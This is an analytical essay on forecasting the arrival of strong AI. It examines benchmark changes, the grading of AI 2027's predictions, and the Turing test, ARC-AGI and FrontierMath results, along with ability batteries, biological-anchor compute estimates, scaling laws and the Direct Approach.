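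Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve it is compared with. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the growth rate of naval ships had been increasing, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

The investigation found no large jumps in AI trends. The ratings of chess programs never jumped by ten or more years' worth of progress at the previous rate between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition didn't either in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a well-known competition by a wide margin, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

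### When the test changes

The discussion so far has assumed that the measure stays fixed, but tests of AI saturate or turn out to contain errors, and their makers replace them. Costa (2026) set out to build a forecast from public data and found that the data would not support one. The resulting paper, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, instead audits the data, covering 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026.

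The plan had been to relate training compute to the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Of the 62 systems, 43 had a known training compute and 26 had a known time horizon, but only seven had both. The gaps are not random, because companies that keep their models closed mostly no longer disclose compute, and METR's measurements in the sample are all of closed models. Any statistical estimate of the relation must therefore assume something about why the figures are missing.

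Costa then compared the results of seven systems on version 1.0 of METR's test and on version 1.1, which replaced it. A difference of one doubling between horizons on the old version corresponded to about 1.206 doublings on the new one. It would have stayed at one doubling if the new version had made every horizon longer or shorter by the same factor. On these figures, a horizon that doubled every six months on the old version would double about every five months on the new one, with no change in the systems.

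Seven systems are very few for such a conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the true stretching could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. Leaving out one system at a time moves the slope between 1.126 and 1.275. The calculation also ignores the uncertainty in the old results. With so few systems, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a change in slope only if the change is about 25% or more. Costa estimates that METR would need to test about 31 systems on both versions to detect a 10% change. A 10% distortion in the growth rate would therefore usually go unnoticed, and it would move a forecast by about a tenth of the waiting time.

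It is even harder to link two different tests. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log odds the slope was 0.976, close to a plain shift. In raw percentages it was 1.312, and in logarithms of the percentages 1.984. The scores are the same in each case, so a forecaster who joins the two tests into one long trend gets a growth rate that depends partly on the choice of scale. (Whether a step at the bottom of a scale equals a step at the top is a related problem for combined scores.)

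A final weakness is that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon programme. These results share the same tasks and scoring method, so an error in either would affect them all. Such an error would not appear as noise around the trend, and the formula for the error variance would miss it. The 73% partly reflects what Costa chose to collect, since the audit is a sample and not a complete list. But recent forecasts rely heavily on the time horizon, and few other groups measure anything similar over the same period.

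### How forecasts of AI have done

People who forecast the arrival of strong AI still get little feedback, but they can check predictions about measures along the way.

The most detailed check concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario with many dated predictions that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). For each quantity, they calculated the ratio of actual pace to predicted pace, so 1 means exactly on pace. They put overall progress at about 0.65, then raised this to about 0.75 in July as more data came in.

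The items differ a good deal:

| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | the scenario's trend | 1.04 or 0.66 of the predicted pace |

The last row has two figures because the project had published a graph with an error. Progress kept pace with the trajectory the project's model implied but fell well short of the one in the graph. The overall grade is also uncertain. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 0.75 in February, and the median would have been 0.84. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure, and they were grading their own predictions on less than a year of data. Part of the shortfall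 reflects a change in their estimates rather than in progress, because they had lowered their figure for how much AI was speeding up research at the start.

Other forecasters mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The review found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own *The case for AGI by 2030* also gave figures that were too low for what a "continuation of trend" would bring by the end of 2026, and Ajeya Cotra's forecast of the time horizon for that year was too low as well.

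The AI Futures Project has repeatedly changed its forecast dates. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The dates moved partly because they now expected the time horizon to double every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. They had also switched to version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon test, so part of the shift of more than a year came from a change in the test.

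In August the dates moved only slightly, but the method changed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that relying on the time horizon had "huge weaknesses". One was that people disagreed strongly about whether its growth would speed up, and that alone could lead to vastly different dates. The update added projections based on revenue and on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up work.

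The November revision was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In July, progress on the scenario's measures had been about three quarters as fast as predicted. All of these forecasters now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI development. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

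A rough estimate of one company's acceleration is weak evidence for such a large change. But if the estimate is right, the acceleration is a more serious problem for the random walk model than any of the shocks. The error formula assumes that the drift is constant and that the forecaster measures it imperfectly. When AI speeds up AI research, the drift depends on the level already reached, so a longer record of slower years narrows the forecast's error range without making the forecast more accurate.

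## When does a test score show that strong AI has arrived?

Even a regular trend needs a threshold *T* that marks the arrival of strong AI. The usual proposal is to set *T* at human-level performance on a test that seems to need general intelligence. AI systems have passed several such tests since late 2024, but people still disagree about whether strong AI is here or even close.

### What a score can imply

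A score is necessary for strong AI if every strong AI would reach it, and sufficient if only a strong AI could reach it. It is evidence of strong AI if strong AIs would reach it more often than weaker systems. The implication condition requires very strong evidence, but not quite sufficiency.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how demanding this is. Suppose a forecaster gives a new system a 10% chance of being strong AI. A strong AI would always pass a certain test, and weaker systems pass it 30% of the time. Out of 100 such systems, 10 are strong AIs and all of them pass. Of the 90 weaker ones, 27 pass. So 37 systems pass, and only 10 of them, or 27%, are strong AIs. In general, if *p* is the starting probability, *a* the pass rate of strong AIs and *b* the pass rate of weaker systems:

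probability of strong AI after a pass = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

In this example, any strong AI would pass the test, but a pass still leaves the probability of strong AI at only 27%. The test would have to let through only about 1.2% of weaker systems to raise that probability to 90%. More tests help if weaker systems pass each one independently. Passing a second test of the same kind would then raise the probability to 55%, and passing a third would raise it to 80%. If the same shortcut gets weaker systems through all three tests, the probability stays at 27%.

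Past results give some evidence about *b*, since they show weaker systems passing or failing. But systems that fall short of strong AI will keep getting better, so *b* rises as AI improves. A system just short of strong AI would pass almost any test. This would make little difference to a forecast of the date, because strong AI would probably follow soon. False signals do more harm when they come from systems that are still decades away from strong AI, as the best chess programs were.

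### What could supply a threshold?

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, compared this kind of forecasting to heating water. The water isn't bubbling and shows no sign that it will, but its temperature has risen from 70°F to 150°F, and at 212°F it will bubble. He hoped to find an underlying quantity in AI that changes as regularly as the temperature, and then to argue that transformative AI becomes likely once that quantity reaches a certain level.

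Forecasters of AI have no accepted theory that links a score to strong AI, and they have never seen what a measure reads when strong AI arrives. Thermometer readings taken as water heats don't indicate that it will boil at 212°F either, but people can learn the boiling point from theory or observation. Physics explains that water boils when its vapour pressure equals the pressure of the surrounding air, which at sea level happens at 212°F. People who know no physics can read the thermometer when the water boils.

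One substitute for physics is to compare machines with people. People can do all the intellectual work that defines strong AI, so their score on a test might serve as *T*. This assumes that a machine that matches a person's score also has that person's other abilities, which was false for chess. The alternative is to test machines on the work itself, as in Nilsson's employment test. A machine that passed nearly all of it would be strong AI by definition, so nobody would need a theory. But such a test is enormous, so most test makers use a small sample of tasks and have to argue that it represents the rest.

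Karnofsky doubted that any general scale of ability would work. AI has not advanced in the order of human schooling, from a fourth-grade science exam up to a doctorate and work worthy of a Nobel Prize. Machines played superhuman chess long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats. He had also often seen one AI researcher call a result huge while another called it a minor advance, and he expected experts to disagree about any definition of the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress.

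### The Turing test

The oldest proposal of this kind compares AI with people in conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from the online platform Prolific. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then decided which was the person. A system that nobody could tell from a person would win half of its games. Over 1,023 games, the systems did as follows:

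| System | Games in which the interrogator took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without one | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, writes very short replies with some slang and doesn't know much about the world. When given instructions to play this persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human significantly more often than the actual people did.

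That is a clear pass, but it is weak evidence of strong AI. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance was one of the better signs that a witness was human, so a strong AI that answered every question as well as it could might fail. Passing is therefore necessary for strong AI only if strong AI must also be good at pretending to be human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test directly measures how humanlike a system seems, and that intelligence is only part of this. They point out that longer tests might be harder to pass. The version Muehlhauser used in 2013 was longer and not limited to text, so the five-minute result doesn't show that a system would pass it.

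### ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet designed a series of tests that measure the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which the Turing test mostly leaves out. The first, ARC-AGI-1, dates from 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the latest version and reviews the earlier ones, reports that people need about 30 seconds for a task. The best entry in a 2020 competition scored about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations.

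Language models did worse on ARC-AGI for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet still did not think o3 was AGI. It failed some very easy tasks, and early results suggested that it might score under 30% on the next version of the test.

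ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids, but the rules take more steps to work out. The released version of o3 got 3%, compared with 60% for the average person, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By the end of 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6%.

ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small computer games. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. For each level that a system completes, its score is the square of the number of actions people needed divided by the number it needed. If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 100, it earns 1%. The best model at launch scored 0.5%, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's results table then shows 7.8% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30%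 for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September.

Part of this jump comes from how the foundation runs the test. To save money, it stops a system that has taken five times as many actions as people need. A system that would need six times as many on every level therefore scores zero, and it could improve a lot before its score rose. The software that connects the model to the game also affects the score. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored at most 62.7% with the standard set-up, which carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a set-up that also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. At low reasoning effort, the same change raised its score from 17.5% to 98%. Even so, 62.7% is far above the scores of early July.

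The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by people, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, so a typical person would not get a perfect score. But on 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person who finished. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while the human testers received about $18 for each game they completed, which matters if the target is AI that works "more cheaply" than people.

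A high score on one version of ARC-AGI has not guaranteed a high score on the next. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3, while a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath tests knowledge that most people don't have. The research organisation Epoch AI commissioned the problems from mathematicians, and the hardest set, Tier 4, can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). GPT-5 Pro raised the record to 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%, and Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

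The rise from 38% to 98% reflects both better models and a corrected test, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the organisation corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed 7 more. Nearly two fifths of the original problems were therefore faulty, and a perfect mathematician might have scored well below 100% on the original test.

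Tier 4 is also a poor test of strong AI. Most professionals couldn't solve a single problem, so an AI could match people in nearly every occupation and still fail. An AI could also solve every problem without being able to do much outside mathematics. For Epoch's next test, *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others 0%. No person had solved these problems, so failing the test is hardly evidence against strong AI.

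### Too narrow, or nearer than critics allow?

| Test | Launch | Best score at or soon after launch | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 20% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | 95.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 100% |

One reading is that the tests were too narrow. ARC Prize takes this view of its own test. It calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress but does not claim that the model is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world mostly doesn't. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay by a sceptic, says that even a score of 100% on such a test could not show that a system is AGI. The essay also described the GPT models' results on ARC-AGI-2 as mostly a flat line, but their scores have since risen.

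The opposite view is that critics dismiss every test once AI passes it, and that strong AI is closer than they admit. The consultancy Forrester went furthest in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. But what Forrester calls the first stage of AGI works within a specific domain under close supervision, which is far less than matching people across nearly all intellectual work.

Failed predictions are better evidence. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, its designers expected that an AI able to finish a game would still need many more actions than a person. GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions per level as a person, on average. Each new version of the test has also lasted less time. It took five years for an AI to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1, at most fifteen months on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3.

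Anyone who took one of these scores as proof that strong AI had arrived would have been wrong, or at least premature. The o3 result is the clearest example, since a model of that name failed almost completely on the same kind of puzzle a few months later. But the passes are still evidence about when strong AI will arrive. A strong AI would have to handle unfamiliar puzzles and games, and in 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that language models ever would. Someone who had that doubt and now considers the puzzles too narrow may be right on both points, but should still expect strong AI sooner than they did before.

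### Why weaker systems pass

The main causes of false signals all raise *b*, the rate at which weaker systems pass. The most basic cause is poor construct validity, which means that a test doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to. The Turing test has this flaw as a test of intelligence, because the interrogators mostly judged style and personality.

Some researchers see the same problem in ARC-AGI. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models' scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI with their rankings on LMArena, a site that ranks models by human preference. Models with higher ARC-AGI scores often ranked no higher on LMArena. This shows that the two measure different things, but not which one is flawed. A test of general intelligence need not predict people's preferences, since people may prefer an answer for its tone.

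Even a valid test can become unreliable once developers make a high score their target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The ARC Prize Foundation explains how this can happen even when the test questions are secret. A developer has a model generate similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then trains it on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, the secret puzzles resemble ones the model has already practised, so solving them no longer shows that it can handle unfamiliar problems.

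The foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions, on purpose or by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 in its reasoning. ARC-AGI files use those numbers for the colours, but the prompt hadn't mentioned the numbers or the test. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI data in training, but it doesn't show how much that data raised its score.

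People can also tailor the software around a model to a test. Researchers built such software using a few public ARC-AGI-3 games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The human designers had supplied the strategy, and it didn't carry over to the second game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet therefore objects to software made for the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use.

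A more direct problem is contamination, in which the test questions or their answers get into the training data. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a sign of it in SWE-bench, a test of fixing software. Given only the description of a fault, models can name the file that contains it far more often for projects in the test than for other projects.

FrontierMath raised the same suspicion, because OpenAI paid for it and had access to 28 of the 48 non-public problems in the original Tier 4. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. According to Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 it didn't. The difference could be chance, but contamination should have made the model do better on the 28. Contamination is also unlikely to explain GPT-6 Astra's 98%, since a model that misses so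 few problems must have solved nearly all the withheld ones.

The mathematical ability was real, but the test was still a poor sign of strong AI because AI's abilities are unusually uneven across tasks. A hard exam reveals much more about a person than about an AI, since a person who can solve research problems in mathematics can almost certainly also run an errand or learn a colleague's name. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 figure of 12% for robots' success at real household tasks, which suggests that robots would do poorly on the coffee test. Agents that write good software can still show weak judgment.

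GPT-6 Astra performs unevenly, even on computer tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 on a broad index of intelligence, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had easily beaten on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch's combined scale showed an improvement, from 162 to 166. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that the model set a record of 170 on the math part of that scale and trailed a competitor on software engineering, 164 to 167.

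### A battery of human abilities

An obvious way to deal with uneven ability is to test many abilities at once. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which mental skills correlate in people. Each of the ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

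| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The profile shows weaknesses that a single test would miss. Neither model could store new long-term memories, such as the name of someone it had met the day before. Developers partly hide this by letting a model reread a very long record of earlier work, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for tasks that build on weeks of experience. They also describe tasks rather than setting fixed questions, so evaluators can keep changing the questions, which makes contamination less likely.

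The total score is harder to defend. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They say that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be severely limited, that other weights would be reasonable, and that people should report the whole profile of scores.

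A full 100 points would be much better evidence than passing any of the tests above, but it would not quite imply strong AI. The battery tests the mathematics of an educated adult, and strong AI would also have to do the work of specialists. GPT-5 already has full marks in the battery's mathematics section, while the more powerful GPT-5 Pro solved only 13% of Tier 4. Hendrycks and colleagues say they aren't measuring economically valuable know-how or predicting automation. Strong AI could also arrive before any system scores 100, because the battery includes reaction times and skill with a mouse pointer, which a strong AI might not need. And if developers train toward the whole list, ten passes are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

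The total rose by 30 points in two years. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take about three more years, until 2028, but two scores are too few to give an error range. Ten of the 30 points came from vision and hearing, in which GPT-4 had scored zero, and a model can gain those abilities only once. The date also depends on how the abilities are weighted. If the weakest ability sets the overall score, as it might if strong AI needs all ten, both models score zero and there is no trend.

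### Tasks that are easy for people

In his 2024 post on o3, Chollet wrote that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". This criterion doesn't require a list of abilities. It also avoids the problem of Goodhart's law rather well, because developers can train toward any published test but not toward every test that somebody might still invent.

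Nobody can observe that it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. People can only search for such tasks and fail to find any, and how much that failure shows depends on how hard they looked. The search has become expensive. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up a game studio, built 135 games and tested about 500 people. Work on the test had begun by December 2024, so it took at least fifteen months to make, and AI then mastered it in less than six. If this continues, designers might give up while many such tasks remain to be found.

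The criterion may also be too strict, because a strong AI could have an odd blind spot, as people have with optical illusions, and designers could keep building tests around it long after the AI had learned every profession. It may be too lenient as well, because most professions aren't easy for regular humans, so tests of tasks that are easy for them could leave those professions out. The tasks in such tests are also short, because designers have to watch many people do them. The ARC-AGI-3 games take at most about 20 minutes. Most people can learn a job over several months, but designers couldn't try out a task that long on ten people three times a week.

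Scores on these tests can't provide the trend to extrapolate. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". The makers choose tasks that current AI can't do, so scores on each new test start near zero. A launch score of 0.5% in 2026 doesn't mean that AI was further from strong AI than in 2020.

How long each test lasts is a more promising measure. For the ARC-AGI series, that time fell from five years to at most fifteen months and then to less than six months. But the three tests differ in design, and developers probably worked harder on the later ones because the series had become famous. This measure also has no clear threshold for strong AI. If a test lasted only a week, that could mean either that AI learns new tasks quickly or that the test's designers had run out of ideas.

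ARC Prize is considering how the next generation of tests could measure open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself. Neither is easy for ordinary people. This may be a first sign that tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI are running out, or the designers may just have become interested in something else.

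## Can computing power or text-prediction error serve as the measure?

A test score stops rising once AI has mastered the test, and scores on the next test start again near zero. Computing power has no top score, and anyone can count calculations the same way for a machine of 1970 and one of 2026. Language models' error in predicting text has a lower limit, but it falls toward that limit along a smooth curve as developers make the models larger and train them on more text. These two are probably the most regular measures of AI. But neither a number of calculations nor a level of prediction error obviously corresponds to any ability, so it is hard to tell what value would show that strong AI has arrived.

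### A threshold from the brain

Many hardware forecasters based their value of *T* on the human brain. Moravec estimated how much computing could do the retina's job, scaled this up to the size of the whole brain and got about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Erdil recounts that in 1999 Kurzweil put the figure at 10¹⁶ and used Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. According to *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 revision of an AI forecast, the computing used to train AI systems had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the hundredfold gap between the two estimates shifts a forecast by only about three years. The worse problem, as Vinge had conceded, was that nobody had the program to run on such hardware.

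Machine learning made this a question about computing as well, because developers now find the program through training instead of writing it themselves. Training takes a great many calculations, so a forecaster can ask how many it would take to find a program as capable as a brain. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) tried to answer this for transformative AI (TAI).

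Cotra estimated that the brain does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. She allowed ten times as many for a model because the designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain. She then used the ratio of calculations to parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in existing networks to estimate that such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Larger models need more training examples, and she used experimental results to estimate how many more.

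The last input is the horizon length, which is roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Predicting the next word takes about a second, while a research project may take years. A year has about 30 million seconds, so the same number of examples takes about 30 million times as much computing with a one-year horizon as with a one-second horizon. Cotra found horizons from a second to several years plausible, which put her median requirement between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ calculations. She combined these figures with others based on a human lifetime, the genome and the whole of evolution, then projected when somebody could afford that much computing. Her median date was 2050, which she moved to 2040 two years later.

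As the Alignment Newsletter explains, all this assumes that training a model that uses about as much computation as a human brain would probably produce transformative AI. For that to be true, current training methods, given enough examples, would have to find whatever evolution and upbringing put into the brain. The brain's speed isn't evidence that they can. Karnofsky wrote in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* that Cotra's method was the best available, but he also said that it puts bounds on the date and doesn't pinpoint it.

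### How the growth rate turned out

GPT-3 took about 10²³ calculations to train in 2020, roughly twelve orders of magnitude below a typical figure from Cotra's report. Forecasters usually measure progress across this gap in effective compute, which is the number of calculations multiplied by a factor for how much better software has made each one. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, says that Cotra's forecast had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, while the real figure was 10.7-fold. By the formula from the first section, twelve orders of magnitude take almost 22 years at the first rate and under 12 at the second, which gives 2042 and 2032. (Cotra's own model let growth slow down, so its date was later.)

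Most of the error came from software. Cotra expected software to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, and she said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

The retrospective adds that a later model of the same kind, by Tom Davidson, predicts AGI in 2030 once it has the right growth rates. But *Takeoff speeds update*, which did the recalculation, shows that the new growth rates moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift, nearly half, came from lowering *T*, the computing required for full automation, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² calculations. There was little evidence for the new value, which relied on a guess that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

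The growth rate is also less certain than smooth hardware trends suggest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates in which the computing needed for a given ability halves every six to eight months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction a year, or a halving every three and a half months, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. If hardware adds another factor of four a year, growth of five orders of magnitude would take five and a half years at the low end of that range and just over two at the high end.

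Better software may not multiply computing power by a single factor, because the gain depends on how much computing is used. In experiments that Epoch describes, replacing an older network design with a modern one reduced the computing needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ calculations and a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Effective compute is meant to have a fixed threshold for strong AI, which raw calculations lack because the number required keeps falling as software improves. However, nobody can count effective compute directly, whereas raw calculations are easy to count.

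Even for raw computing power, the growth rate now depends on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Publications* page for November 2026 says total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while spending on computing grew fourfold at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch also reports, in its article on software, that AI's abilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

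### Erdil's case for starting from the brain

Erdil agrees that brain-based estimates are rough but prefers them to extrapolating from what AI can currently do. One of his examples of such extrapolation is a 2013 economics paper by Frey and Osborne, who expected computers to take over tasks that programmers could reduce to explicit rules. That described the software of the time well, but within a decade neural networks were doing many tasks for which nobody could have written rules.

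The brain, by contrast, shows that certain resources are enough for every task a person can do. Erdil lists these as about 10¹⁵ calculations a second to run the brain, 10²⁴ calculations in total to train it over the first 30 years of life, and the data a person takes in during that time. AI developers can now match all of these for most tasks. They lack the brain's learning algorithm, which must be much smaller than 100 megabytes because it has to fit in the genome. Evolution found it with far fewer than 10⁴⁵ calculations, a limit based on how much useful computation was physically possible.

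To get a probability from this, Erdil assumes that finding such an algorithm takes somewhere between the amount of computing people have already used, at most about 10³⁰ calculations, and 10⁴⁵ calculations, with each order of magnitude equally likely. He expects the total used to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of the fifteen orders of magnitude and give a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, but thinks the true chance is considerably higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

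This argument works even for tasks that AI can't do at all, an advantage over test scores. But the even spread over fifteen orders of magnitude reflects ignorance, and the answer depends heavily on where the spread ends. If it ended at 10³⁵, on the grounds that evolution searches wastefully, the same three orders of magnitude would give 60%. The argument also shows why training compute alone is a poor sign of strong AI. The largest training runs passed 10²⁴ calculations around 2023, but the models they produced could not do everything a 30-year-old can.

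### Error in predicting text

Text is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over a large body of text. A model that always assigned equal probability to seven tokens, including the correct one, would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95.

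In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They found that the final loss *L* depends on the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D* in a simple way:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. The other two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow. With the published values of *α* (0.34) and *β* (0.28), halving both terms takes about eight times as many parameters and twelve times as much text. This scaling law is named after Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained based on their results. The law was still widely used in October 2026, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026).

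People are probably worse at predicting tokens than any GPT model, so a person's loss on the same text would not work as the threshold. In 2021 Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, instead treated *E* as roughly human level. He later recognized that the formula reaches *E* only with infinite computing power, so the threshold would have to be slightly above *E*, by an amount still to be determined.

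### The Direct Approach

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed an answer that became known as the Direct Approach. It begins with a judge who reads a text one token at a time and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

An ideal judge would know exactly how likely a person and the model each were to write every token. If a person was twice as likely to write the next one, the odds in favour of a person double. Adding up the logarithms of these factors gives the total evidence. On human text, the average evidence per token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from people, and this equals *L* − *E*, provided that *E* really is the unpredictability of human writing. A judge who starts with even odds therefore reaches odds of 10 to 1 after about this many tokens:

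*n* = ln 10 / (*L* − *E*)

Real judges miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that these judges need *s* times as many tokens as an ideal judge, where *s* is the slowdown factor. They define the model's *k*-performance as the length at which a skilled human judge can reliably tell the model's text from human text.

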